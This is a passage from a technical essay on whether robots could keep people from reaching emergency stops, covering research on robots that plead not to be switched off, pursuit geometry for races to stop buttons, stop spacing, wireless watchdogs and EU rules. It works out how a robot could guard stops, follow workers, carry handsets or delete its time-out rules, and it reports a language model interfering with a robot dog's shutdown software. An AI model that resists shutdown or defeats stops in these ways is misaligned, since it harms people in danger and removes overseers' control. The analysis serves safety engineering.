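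Researchers have also studied people who could switch a robot off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid that an experimenter secretly controlled. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

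| | People | Left the robot on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot objected | 43 | 13 (30%) | 10.0 seconds |
| The robot was silent | 42 | 1 (2%) | 4.7 seconds |

Even people who switched the robot off took about five seconds longer when it objected. They hesitated longest after a businesslike conversation, averaging 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 after a friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest this was because the robot's emotional plea clashed with its earlier manner.

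The switch also caused delays, because users had to hold Nao's button down to turn it off. Of the 71 people who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt. An emergency stop that works with a single press avoids this problem, but it does not keep people from hesitating.

Those participants had a free choice, so leaving the robot on went against nobody's wishes. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students in advance to switch Nao off at the end of a task. When they were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of the 106 students, 35 (33%) didn't switch it off, including people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The average decision took 19.6 seconds. Putting the participant in charge of the robot during the task didn't significantly change how many complied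 with its request.

The two experiments agree closely, but Őrsi and colleagues had no group with a silent robot, so they can't separate the effect of the plea from ordinary uncertainty. More importantly, nobody in either experiment was in danger. Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026), in *When a feature becomes a bug*, came a little closer by asking 519 people online to imagine a faulty home robot that might put the household at risk and that pleaded with them not to reset it, as the manufacturer wanted. People who tend to see human qualities in things were less willing to deactivate the robot, but this explained only about 4% of the variation. The published totals imply an average willingness of roughly 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so most people said they would deactivate it, though this is easier to say in a questionnaire than to do in front of the robot.

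A robot doesn't need a face or a voice to affect people in this way. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial-style robotic arm that had seemed to follow their work for about two minutes. When its motors cut out at once, most of the students who saw it described the arm as having died. When it folded up slowly before losing power, most said it had gone to sleep, and they liked it better. Slow folding would suit a routine shutdown, but it would be a poor design for an emergency stop if it delayed the stop or moved the arm towards someone.

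These delays do not apply directly to a factory, where a worker who sees the welding arm dragging a colleague has a strong reason to act, and a plea from another robot nearby might have little effect. Still, five seconds can be enough for an injury. Employers could reduce the hesitation by having staff practise pressing the stop, and robot makers could program their machines never to object to a stop or discourage anyone from using one.

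### Putting the abilities together

None of these robots combined all four abilities. The PR2 reacted to people without a human steering it, but it stood where the researchers had put it and couldn't follow anyone. The G1 could work a disconnect, but it relied on a person's judgement. The sprinting robots ran on a track with nobody in their way.

Combining the abilities is harder than the separate results suggest, because a failure at any step lets the person through. If a robot succeeded at each of four steps 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would succeed at all four about 66% of the time. At 70% for each step, it would do so about 24% of the time. These compounding failures make it less likely that a robot could guard a stop reliably. They are much less reassuring about a robot that does so occasionally, because a person in danger has to get past that particular robot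 on that particular occasion.

A human operator could supply the missing abilities today. Someone steering a humanoid through a headset can recognise a stop, see who is coming and guess what they intend, so the robot only has to move and block the way. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for a robot under a malicious person's control than for one acting on its own. Even then, a light robot would have trouble holding off two adults willing to push it.

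## Several stops in different places

A robot that can keep a person from reaching one stop does not necessarily satisfy premise 3, which requires every stop that people could use to be within the robot's reach. If another button is at the far end of the hall, the person can walk to that one. Whether this helps depends mostly on the distances and on how fast the person and the robot move.

### A race to the button

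A person beats the robot to a stop if

person's distance ÷ person's speed + time to press < robot's distance ÷ robot's speed

Suppose a button is 8 metres from a worker and 15 metres from a robot. The worker walks at 1.6 metres a second, arrives after 5 seconds and takes another half a second to press the button. The robot reaches the button before the worker has pressed it only if it averages more than 2.7 metres a second.

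The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* confirms that the 2024 edition uses 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 for a moving hand or arm. These speeds don't cover running, jumping or falling, and ISO notes that people may approach faster or slower. Axelent's *Conveying systems* cites a conveyor standard that uses only 0.8 metres a second for people walking on rollers or chains.

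A designer placing a light curtain needs to know how soon someone could reach the danger, so it is cautious to assume a high walking speed. For a stop button, that assumption could underestimate how long a person takes to reach it, so a cautious designer would also repeat the calculation with a slower speed.

### The ground a person can reach first

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied this kind of race as the problem of guarding a target. An attacker tries to reach a target, a defender tries to intercept the attacker, and each can see where the other is. Later researchers added more players, obstacles and limited sensing, and they call these versions reach-avoid games. Here, the person going to the button is the "attacker" and the robot is the "defender".

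If the person and the robot move at the same speed, the boundary between them is the perpendicular bisector, the line that cuts the gap between them in half at a right angle. The person reaches everything on their own side first. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) uses the same line for a defender protecting a moving target, where the defender intercepts the attacker on the bisector.

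If the robot is faster, the boundary closes into a circle around the person, known as an Apollonius circle. Lee and Bakolas (2021), in *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space*, give its size. Let D be the distance between the two and g the person's speed divided by the robot's. Then

radius = g × D ÷ (1 − g²)

and the centre lies g² × D ÷ (1 − g²) behind the person, on the side away from the robot.

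If a robot moves at 3.2 metres a second, twice walking speed, and starts 6 metres from a worker, the worker can get first to any stop inside a circle with a radius of 4 metres, centred 2 metres behind the worker. The circle extends 2 metres from the worker towards the robot and 6 metres in the opposite direction. If the robot is slower than the worker, the circle surrounds the robot instead, and the worker can get first to any stop outside it.

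A faster robot can guard several stops against one person only if all of them lie outside that person's circle, the area the person can reach before the robot. Each extra stop is another place the person might reach first.

*One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Dorothy, Maity and colleagues, 2021) proved that a faster pursuer can stop a person from dodging out of the circle, which had long been unclear. A pursuer using the paper's steering rule catches the person inside the original circle, or as close to its edge as the designer likes, however the person moves. A robot that just heads for the person's current position has no such guarantee, and the person can lead it far enough off course to get outside the circle.

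### Two stops 40 metres apart

If two emergency stops for the same machine are 40 metres apart, at opposite ends of a hall, a worker standing halfway between them is 20 metres from each. Reaching either one takes 12.5 seconds at walking speed.

If a robot is waiting at the left-hand stop and the worker sets off for the right-hand one, the robot has to cover 40 metres in 12.5 seconds, a speed of 3.2 metres a second. At that speed, the worker's circle just touches the right-hand stop. The table does not include the robot's reaction time or the time the worker takes to press the stop.

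| Where the robot starts | Speed it needs if the worker goes at 0.8 m/s | At 1.6 m/s (walking) | At 4 m/s (running) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one stop, with the worker heading for the other | 1.6 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Halfway between that stop and the worker | 1.2 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Beside the worker | 0.8 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 4 m/s |

The robot does much better if it ignores the buttons and follows the worker, because it then only has to keep pace. Even if it starts a metre behind, a robot moving at 1.68 metres a second would reach the button at the same time as the worker. AgiBot's X2, which has a top speed of 1.5 metres a second, would narrowly fail, as it would still be more than a metre away when the worker arrived. A head start towards one end wouldn't help, because the worker could turn round.

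A second stop is a real obstacle to a robot that waits at a button, but it hardly hinders a reasonably quick one that follows the worker. However, a robot with deliveries to make would usually lose more by following the worker all shift than by being stopped.

A badly programmed guard can also fail when it has two targets to protect. Dorothy and colleagues simulated a defender that always protected whichever target was in more danger. An attacker that headed straight up between the two made the defender switch back and forth, and eventually got through. Designing a building to rely on this weakness would be unwise, because the steering rule in the same paper removes it.

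### When two people set off

If two workers leave the middle of the hall for opposite ends, the robot can stay with only one of them. The other presses the stop 12.5 seconds later.

*Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Hu, Bui and Chen, 2023) describes a game in which one defender faces two attackers and wins only if it stops both. The defender may catch one and then go after the other, so a fast enough defender can sometimes win. But a caught attacker is out of the game, whereas a blocked worker can start walking again as soon as the robot leaves. To keep workers from both stops, the robot would have to prevent the first worker from setting off again, for example by knocking them down or trapping them behind a door.

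The workers don't have to move at the same moment. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (Pourghorban and Maity, 2025) studies one defender facing attackers who arrive one after another. The defender starts each encounter where the last one ended, so an attacker who can't get through can still draw it to a bad position for the next.

In the hall, the first worker might walk to the left-hand stop with the robot following. A second worker, 5 metres from the right-hand stop, can reach it in 3.1 seconds. To get there first, the robot would have to cover the length of the hall at 12.8 metres a second, slightly faster than even Unitree's Superman ran in the company's video.

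Extra stops therefore help most when several people can act at once, and only if they go to different stops. People who see an accident are likely to all head for the nearest button, so employers could include splitting up in their emergency drills. A person working alone at night gets much less protection from the second stop than the day shift does.

Two robots, one parked at each stop, can block any number of people from both stops without moving, provided that nobody can push past them. For larger groups, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, work out which defenders can beat which attackers, then pair them to stop as many attackers as possible. For an attacker faster than any single defender, *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) derives formulas for the trade-off between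 adding defenders and using ones that are faster or have a longer reach.

Having several stops in different places matters in a warehouse where a dozen robots run the same software, because one bad instruction could reach all of them. Planning for a single misbehaving robot may not be enough.

### A cord along the wall

A pull cord is a cable attached to a safety switch. It can run the length of a wall, and a tug anywhere along it halts the machine. *Using E-Stops Over Longer Spans* (Hopkins, 2021) recommends one for a long conveyor that people load and unload along its whole length, where a guard would get in their way.

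Suppose a worker stands 2 metres from the cord and takes 1.25 seconds to reach it. A robot moving at 3 metres a second covers 3.75 metres in that time, so to block the worker it must start within 3.75 metres of the point where the worker will grab the cord.

The worker can improve on this by walking at a slant. If the robot is against the wall, 3.2 metres from the nearest point of the cord, the worker can aim about 1.3 metres further along, away from the robot. That adds less than 40 centimetres to the worker's path and 1.3 metres to the robot's. By Lee and Bakolas's condition for a straight boundary, 3.2 metres is the furthest the robot can be and still arrive in time. A robot waiting in one spot can therefore protect only about 6 metres of a 40-metre wall from a worker who starts at the same distance from the cord.

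A cord also has no single point for a robot to block. A robot standing close to a button can stay in a person's way while moving a quarter as fast as they do. With a cord, when the person moves a metre along the wall, the robot has to move a metre too to stay between them and the cord.

Pulling the cord takes a little time. According to the trade site bulk-online, the European standard for pull-cord stops limits the pull to 200 newtons (about 45 pounds) and the cord's movement to 400 millimetres. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers that distance in a fifth of a second, during which the robot travels another 60 centimetres.

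A slow reaction puts the robot at a much greater disadvantage. In the game that Zhao and colleagues analyse, the defender sees the attacker's position only after a fixed delay. It stands still at the start while the attacker moves freely, which enlarges the area the attacker can reach first. With a delay of half a second, the robot at the wall has to be within about 1.7 metres instead of 3.2, and with a full second it has to be within 20 centimetres.

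Zhao and colleagues also describe how a delayed defender can keep following the attacker's old positions forever. To avoid this, the defender's reach has to exceed the distance the attacker covers during the delay, which is 0.8 metres for a walking person and a half-second delay. Their attacker knows the delay and exploits it. A frightened worker won't know it, but heading straight for the cord at full speed is close to the best strategy anyway.

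### What the race leaves out

These games end when the defender catches the attacker. A real robot that gets to the button first still has to hold its position there, so in this respect the games understate how hard the robot's task is.

They overstate people's chances in other ways. A worker whose sleeve is caught in the machine can't walk to any stop, so only stops near colleagues who have noticed can help. The race starts when someone sets off, so it leaves out the time they spend realising that something is wrong. A delay before setting off doesn't help the robot much, because it can't yet tell which way the person will go, but the machine keeps running in the meantime.

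A door can help either the worker or the robot. If it takes three seconds to open, it slows the worker by three seconds, but it may keep out a robot that has no arms. Fear mostly helps the robot, since people may avoid a button just because a robot is standing next to it, even if the robot would have let them pass. This makes a second stop more valuable than it would be if only the race to reach it mattered.

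### How far apart stops are in practice

ISO 13850 sets no maximum distance between emergency stops. As Hopkins points out, it leaves the spacing to the risk assessment. The European Commission's guidance says only that most machines need one or more emergency stops. Standards for particular kinds of machine can be more precise.

*E-Stop*, a guide from the sensor maker Leuze, compares two standards. The 2014 standard for packaging machines, EN 415-10, limits the walk to a stop to 5 metres, so the buttons can be at most 10 metres apart. For conveyors, a 2018 draft of EN 619 allowed up to 40 metres between stops on straight lines more than 80 metres long, which gives the same 20-metre walk as in the hall. The final version came out in 2022 (BSI, *BS EN 619:2022*), so designers should check the distance there rather than in the draft.

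The next table puts a worker halfway between two stops and a robot at one of them, with the worker walking to the other.

| Distance between stops | Worker's walking time | Speed the robot needs if it reacts at once | If it reacts after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m (draft conveyor rule) | 12.5 s | 3.2 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| 10 m (packaging rule) | 3.1 s | 3.2 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| 4 m (for comparison) | 1.25 s | 3.2 m/s | 16 m/s |

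Spacing the stops more closely helps a lot against a robot that is slow to react, but not against one that reacts instantly, which needs twice the worker's speed at any spacing. The better reason for closer spacing is that it helps even when no robot is in the way, because twelve seconds is a long time to leave a machine running with someone caught in it.

### Which machines each button halts

The second button in the hall is a backup only because both buttons halt the same machine. If each halted a different machine, the robot could keep one running by blocking access to a single button.

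ISO allows emergency stops to have overlapping spans of control, so a robot that blocks one button need not leave part of a machine without a stop. A conveyor might have three sections, with a button beside each. If each button halts only its own section, a robot standing at the first button blocks the only stop for the first section. If each button also halts the neighbouring sections, the end sections have two stops each and the middle one has three. If each button halts the whole line, the robot would have to block all three to prevent a person from stopping it.

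Leuze advises designers to extend a button's span of control, where appropriate, to everything visible from it. This suits people in a hurry, who tend to press a button they can see and expect it to stop the machine they can see. The advice is harder to apply to a mobile robot, which may be visible from one button now and from another a minute later. Unless designers include the robot in the span of every button along its route, adding more wall buttons won't help people stop the robot, though it will give them more ways to stop the conveyor that the robot is keeping them from.

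### What extra stops cost

Each extra button is another that someone can press by accident, and an accidental press causes more stoppages when the button halts several machines. Suppose people bump each button once a year. Ten buttons that each halt one machine would cause ten machine stoppages a year. If each button halted all ten machines, they would cause a hundred.

Hopkins says that pull cords can trip by accident when someone bumps them while loading or when a change in temperature alters the tension, and that setting up a long one usually takes two people. He warns that staff are more likely to defeat a safety device that gives them trouble. A stop that someone has tied off to keep the line running is worse than no stop, because people will still run to it in an emergency.

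He recommends a newer switch that reacts only to a sudden pull and ignores slow changes in tension, such as those from someone leaning on the cord. His employer, Rexel, distributes this equipment, so his recommendation isn't neutral. The design should reduce false alarms, but he doesn't mention that a machine slowly pressing a person against the cord might not trip the switch, or that a robot could rest against the cord without stopping anything.

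The wiring is simple when all the buttons belong to one machine, because designers may connect several in series. According to Leuze, machines that share stops each need an extra two-channel safety output to report the state of their own buttons to a central controller, and an extra two-channel input to receive stop signals from the others, unless a safety data network carries both. Many machines then depend on the central controller.

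Sites also have to test all these buttons. Control Design quotes safety manager Mark Eitzman as saying that each test puts some strain on the equipment, and that sites should weigh this against the need to know that the stop works.

Adding buttons with different spans of control also makes it harder to know which one to press. ISO wants people to be able to tell what a button halts from its position or a pictogram, without reading text or already knowing the plant. Leuze complains that the standard doesn't clearly define what the marking should look like. Halting everything from every button avoids the problem but causes the hundred stoppages. With narrower spans, a visitor may press the nearest button, see the machine keep running, and have to walk 25 seconds to the other end of the hall.

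## Wireless stops and machines that need continuous permission to run

However many stops a hall has, a person must still reach one and press it, because the machine keeps running unless someone acts (premise 4). Engineers can build machines for which this premise is false.

With many wireless stops, the operator presses a button on a handset, and the robot halts when it receives the handset's message. If the robot has knocked the handset out of the operator's hand, or the handset's battery is flat, no message arrives and the robot keeps moving. The alternative is to require continuous permission to run, where a transmitter repeats a signal many times a second and the robot may move only while the signal keeps arriving.

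The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules for wireless machine controls in IEC 62745. The draft second edition (IEC, 2025) calls a stop "active" when the machine halts on command and "passive" when it halts because there is no valid signal.

A passive stop doesn't by itself solve the problem of a robot that blocks people. Suppose a transmitter beside the welding cell's panel sends a mobile robot permission to run ten times a second until someone presses a button. The robot stops if the transmitter fails, but it can keep running by keeping everyone away from the button, because the transmitter goes on sending permission. Whether the robot stops when it blocks people depends on who or what has to act for the permission to continue.

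| Design | What keeps the machine moving | If a robot keeps people from acting |
|---|---|---|
| Button that sends a stop command | Nothing | The machine keeps moving |
| Closed stop circuit | An unbroken loop of wire | The machine keeps moving |
| Transmitter that repeats its signal unaided | A working transmitter and radio link | The machine keeps moving |
| Hold-to-run switch | A hand on the switch | The machine stops when the hand lets go |
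| Confirmation at intervals | A person's regular button press | The machine stops when a press is overdue |

An independent device can also withdraw the permission to run. For example, a laser scanner could monitor the floor in front of the welding cell's control cabinet, and the arm could run only while that floor was clear. A robot that blocked the supply disconnect would then stop the arm, as would a trolley left in front of the cabinet. The scanner would need a delay of a few seconds so that people walking past did not stop the arm.

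### Closed stop circuits

The simplest permission signal is a voltage. *Emergency stop*, from MiR, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, describes a circuit for emergency stop buttons on equipment mounted on top of a robot. The circuit is a loop that any number of buttons can share. While the loop is closed, the input pins carry 24 volts and the robot can operate. A pressed button, a snapped wire or a loose connector breaks the loop, which drops the pins to 0 volts and triggers an emergency stop.

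If there are no stop buttons on top, the installer has to close the loop with a dummy plug, or the robot won't run. The plug keeps the loop closed, so nobody can withdraw permission to run from there, although the robot's own stop buttons still work.

Some faults can disable a stop button without stopping the robot. MiR warns that a button may fail after too many uses, so it tells users to save the buttons for emergencies and check that they work. Two crushed wires that touch each other could also bypass a button, so safety circuits usually have two channels and compare them.

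A closed circuit makes the stop more reliable, but premise 4 still holds because the current flows until someone presses a button. The circuit also can't connect a wall button to a mobile robot.

### Switches that someone has to hold

A programmer working inside the welding cell carries a teach pendant with an enabling switch. The arm can move only while the programmer holds this switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the programmer has to release the switch completely before the arm can move again. A plain hold-to-run control has only two positions, pressed and released.

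This design is the clearest case where premise 4 is false. If a robot knocks the programmer down or pulls the pendant away, the switch opens. To keep the arm moving, the robot would have to hold the switch at the right pressure itself. Tape can defeat a two-position switch fairly easily, but it is harder to hold a three-position switch in its middle position that way.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), if a machine has to run with a guard removed, its hazardous functions may operate only through controls that need sustained action. The same applies to the movement of self-propelled machines that a person walks with.

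A hold-to-run handset would have suited the dancing robot in Cupertino, since an employee could have stopped the routine by letting go. It is impractical for a delivery robot because someone would have to hold the switch all day, so the robot would save little labor.

### Numbered messages and a watchdog

In the Siemens humanoid cell, the permission travels by radio from a safety controller outside the robot. Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that doesn't rely on the network being dependable. It puts the checks into the messages and the devices at each end:

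1. The safety controller sends a message containing a sequence number and a check code calculated from the contents.
2. Software on the robot recalculates the code to detect a garbled message, and checks the number to detect one that is missing, repeated or out of order.
3. Each valid message restarts the watchdog. The radio link normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog allows up to 192.
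4. If the watchdog runs out, the robot's balancing software brings it to a standstill.

The numbers are necessary because a network can store a message and deliver it late. Without them, an old "run" message might keep the robot moving after someone had pressed the stop button.

The researchers tested lost communication in 12 trials, three for each of four methods: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind it and stopping the safety controller. The robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to come to a standstill.

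Those trials are also relevant to premise 3, because they show four places besides the emergency stop button where a person could halt the robot. Someone who can't reach the button might be able to switch off the access point in another room. The access point isn't a proper emergency stop, and few people would think of it in a hurry, but a robot trying to keep itself running would have to guard it too.

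A permission signal can let the wall disconnect stop a battery-powered robot. If the transmitter is powered only by the circuit that the disconnect cuts, opening the disconnect stops every robot that relies on the signal. However, a power outage would also stop them all, and some might stop in front of panels or exits.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

A watchdog adds a delay, because the robot keeps moving until the time-out has passed:

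stopping distance = speed × time-out + braking distance

Suppose the time-out is 0.5 seconds and the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second. In the worst case, the signal fails just after a valid message, and the robot travels 0.75 metres before the watchdog times out. Rainbow Robotics advises RBQ users to allow one metre for stopping, which brings the total to 1.75 metres.

That may be too far for someone directly in front of the robot, who has to rely on its sensors. It is still much better than waiting for a person to run to a button. If that takes four seconds, the same robot travels 6 metres before it starts to brake.

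A shorter time-out reduces the distance but makes needless stops more common, because radio messages are sometimes lost. The next table assumes ten messages a second, a robot that runs day and night, and independent message losses.

| Time-out | Stopping distance | Needless stops if 1% of messages are lost | If 10% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.3 m | 86 a day | Thousands a day |
| 0.5 s | 1.75 m | One in about 32 years | 8 a day |
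| 1 s | 2.5 m | Practically none | One in about 35 years |

On these assumptions, letting the robot travel an extra 45 centimetres before it stops makes unwanted stops rare. But real message losses come in bursts. A robot behind a steel rack may lose every message for several seconds, and it would then stop there, where the link can't recover by itself.

Better radio coverage is the obvious remedy, and keeping the robot within range of a single access point also helps. Ding and colleagues did this, and they could use a shorter time-out because the robot never had to switch access points. They haven't yet measured how often their cell stops needlessly. That figure will matter to any factory considering the design, because staff who have to restart a robot several times a shift will be tempted to lengthen or disable the time-out.

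### Rules for portable and wireless stops

A worker with a wireless stop button on their belt doesn't have to get to a button on the wall before the robot does. Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* (2023) quotes several industry specialists, including Noah Greene of the equipment maker Phoenix Contact, who gives the example of a technician inside a machine whose fixed stop is just out of reach. Greene and the other specialists work for companies that sell safety equipment, but the example is sound.

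Wireless emergency stops are legal in the United States and Europe under some conditions, according to Control Design. A wireless stop, like a wired one, needs a physical button that latches, and it can't be the machine's only emergency stop. It must also meet at least performance level c, or higher if the machine's risk assessment requires it. The reset should generally be at the machine, so that someone looks for the cause there before restarting it.

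ISO (2015) requires the emergency stop function to be available at all times. A stop command sent by radio can't meet that requirement during a dropout. A passive stop addresses this by halting the machine when the signal is lost. The IEC draft therefore requires safety-related wireless controls to have an automatic stop, and portable handsets to have a manual stop as well.

The draft also lets people use the passive stop deliberately. A handset must have a quick way to end its transmission, such as a power switch or a battery that comes out without tools. If the stop button jams, the operator can stop the machine by pulling out the battery.

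When the link comes back, the machine must not restart by itself. It has to ignore commands until it receives a neutral message, one containing no command for hazardous movement. If an operator is still pressing "forward" when the signal returns, the machine does not move until they let go and press again.

An inactive handset is dangerous because it looks like a working one. Someone may grab it from a shelf, press the red button and lose several seconds before realising that it controls nothing. The IEC draft requires the handset to indicate when it is transmitting, for example with a light. To prevent the same confusion, ISO 13850 calls for buttons that light up only while active, covers over inactive buttons, or a proper storage place for unused handsets.

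A light on the handset can show that it is sending but can't confirm that the robot is receiving. The draft calls a reception indicator useful but doesn't require one. The lack of an indicator hardly matters if the robot depends on that handset for permission to run, because a robot that receives no signal has already stopped. The danger is greater where several handsets look alike. Each message carries an address code so that it affects only the intended machine, so pressing stop on the wrong handset leaves the dangerous robot running.

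Voting on the draft of these rules closed in February 2026, and publication is planned for June 2027. The current edition, IEC (2017), already includes emergency and automatic stops. But neither edition would cover the radio link in the Siemens cell, because the standard applies only to controls that a person operates.

### The supervisory function in European law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's machinery regulation will apply a form of permission to run to autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that carry out their safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote person. That person may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

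The text doesn't require anyone to be watching continuously. It defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" by means of a device. A robot could apparently keep working while its supervisor was at lunch, as long as the device was on and could deliver alerts. The supervisory clause also sets no limit on how long a robot may continue after the function becomes inactive.

The regulation is stricter for remote-controlled machines, which have a driver. They must stop automatically and immediately if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This is effectively a watchdog timer, although the regulation doesn't set the time limit.

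Another condition allows the supervisor to give orders only when able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera. The drafters probably wanted to prevent people from restarting a robot they couldn't see. Read literally, however, the condition also covers stopping, so a robot parked in front of the camera could deprive the supervisor of the remote stop. A manufacturer would be wise to make the machine halt when the camera view is lost.

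The supervisory function is even more important because the general section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, doesn't apply to the travelling function of self-propelled machinery, which has separate braking rules. An autonomous machine must also work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

Manufacturers don't yet have an official interpretation. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry, describes supervision as a "possibility". That fits the words "where relevant" but understates how strict the requirement is when it applies. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026. The notes won't be legally binding even when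 finished. Robots that reached the market under the old rules before the January date can remain on sale.

### Who renews the permission

A permission signal shows that something is still sending it, but the sender may be only a computer program. Spot, a four-legged robot, is a good example because Boston Dynamics, its maker, documents the mechanism in detail.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how one or more outside devices must keep checking in for the motors to have power. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the device must return it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't restart the timer. A correct answer shows that the device is responding now rather than replaying an old recording, but a program can produce it without a person, and the company's own software library does so automatically. DroneDeploy's robot-management software also has a setting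 that lets its own agent take over the device's role.

The time-out on Spot's main stop device can be set as long as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. With that setting, the system again depends on a person sending an explicit stop command, because the time-out would come too late. Since software version 3.3, Spot can also run without this stop service.

A newer service allows a more gradual response to lost contact. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts an automatic return after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. That is reasonable for a robot that has lost its signal in an empty plant, but less so with a person in its path, because at 1.5 metres a second the robot could travel 37.5 metres before it cuts motor power.

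Programs connected to Spot can add or remove these rules at any time, and Spot can operate without any of them. A language model with the same access might be able to delete the rule that would stop the robot. The model that controlled Palisade Research's robot dog interfered with the dog's shutdown software in a similar way, so a model that steers a robot shouldn't also have permission to change the robot's time-outs.

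Sites can require that a person control a robot's permission to run. UW Robot Learning, a university laboratory, requires operators who take Spot outdoors to set up the control tablet as a stop, even when a program is driving the robot, and to have at least two people present. These rules don't guarantee that anyone is paying attention, since a tablet can keep sending its check-in signal from inside a bag.

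Regular confirmation by a supervisor would be a stronger test. If the supervisor had to press a button every 30 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second could travel 45 metres plus its braking distance after the last press. The supervisor would have to press the button 960 times in an eight-hour shift, and most people would soon do it without looking. This limits how long an abandoned robot can keep working, but it is far too slow to protect someone beside the robot.

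A robot could also obstruct the person with the handset by pinning their arm or by picking up the handset after they put it down. If the handset repeats its signal automatically, a robot carrying it stays in range and keeps its permission to run. A hold-to-run switch avoids both problems but requires constant effort. Alternatively, someone beyond the robot's reach could control the permission, although that person may know less about what is happening on the floor.

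Anyone who can forge valid messages can keep a robot running, so the link also needs protection against tampering.

### A cut-off that the main computer can't override

Even if the permission lapses on time, something inside the robot still has to stop the motors. In the Siemens cell, stopping them depends on the robot's computer, which isn't built to safety standards. On a wheeled robot, a frozen computer might leave the motors turning at the last speed it set.

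An independent cut-off removes this dependence. It has its own receiver and watchdog, and it controls switches between the battery and the motors. The main computer can request a stop but cannot close the switches again. If the permission lapses, the cut-off disconnects the power regardless of what the rest of the software is doing. This restores the main advantage of the welding arm's button, which is that software cannot override an open contact.

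Spot partly works this way. Its firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, verifies communication with the main stop device, but Boston Dynamics still describes the service as a software stop. The device can request an immediate power cut or have the robot stop and sit down before cutting power.

The regulation requires mobile machines to have an easily accessible device for disconnecting the battery. Both this device and a cut-off that reacts to a missing signal are independent of the software, but someone has to go up to the robot to disconnect the battery, while the cut-off works from any distance.

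On a wheeled robot with brakes that spring closed, an independent cut-off has few drawbacks beyond the price of the parts and some needless stops. A two-legged robot falls over when the cut-off trips, and an X2 could land on someone more than a metre away. With the half-second time-out and 10% message loss in the table above, it would fall eight times a day.

Two time-outs would avoid most of these falls by letting the robot sit down before it loses power. The balancing software could start lowering the robot after half a second without a signal, and the cut-off could cut power after three seconds. If the software failed to respond to the lost signal, the robot could walk 4.5 metres before losing power and falling.

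This works only if the robot can get down in time. Ding and colleagues describe a learned monitor that predicts whether a robot can still come to a balanced stop, and triggers the stop before it becomes impossible. That should prevent some falls, but its predictions are only probabilities, so the independent timer would still be necessary. Three seconds is too long for someone standing in the robot's way, though it is short compared with the two hours an X2 can walk on a full battery.

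## Stops held by people outside the robot's reach

Premise 3 requires that the robot can reach every stop people could use. A quick robot can follow a worker to a second button at the far end of the hall. But someone in a locked room, another city or a government office may also be able to halt a warehouse robot, and it can't physically block them.

An outside stop works only if the person holding it:

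1. learns of the emergency;
2. has the authority to act;
3. can act without passing the robot;
4. controls something that the dangerous machine depends on.

The third condition applies to signals as well as people. A remote operator's stop command usually goes to the robot's own computer, which must then carry it out. Withholding something the robot needs, such as its permission to run, can stop it even if the computer doesn't carry out the command. The first condition has a similar weakness, because an operator who sees the hall only through the robot's cameras has no independent view of what the robot is doing.

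The fourth condition depends on which machine is hurting someone. Suppose a delivery robot stands in front of the welding cell's panel while the cell's arm drags a worker. Halting the delivery robot leaves it blocking the panel. The person outside has to stop the arm or get the delivery robot to move.

| Who holds the stop | Learns of the emergency | Has authority | Acts without passing the robot | Controls |
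|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room in the building | By phone or fixed camera | Usually | If the robot can't get in | Mains supply, permission signal |
| Fleet operator | From a call or the robot's data | Over its own robots | Yes, but the robot's software has to obey | Orders to the robots |
| Company running the AI model | From a call or automated monitoring | Over its own service | Yes | The model's output, if the model runs remotely |
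| Electricity utility | From a call | Over its own lines | Yes, unless robots work at its switches | Mains supply |
| Public authority | From a call or report | Where a law provides it | Yes, but a company has to obey | The company's permit |

### A control room in the same building

A supervisor down the corridor knows the site and can watch the hall on fixed cameras. If engineers have wired the room for it, the supervisor can cut power to the welding cell and to the transmitter whose signal the mobile robots need to run.

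If a worker's call takes 10 seconds to connect, the explanation another 10 and the supervisor's response 5, the total is 25 seconds, twice as long as the unobstructed walk from the middle of the hall to either stop. But a robot following the worker doesn't delay the call, and a supervisor who sees the accident on camera might act within a few seconds.

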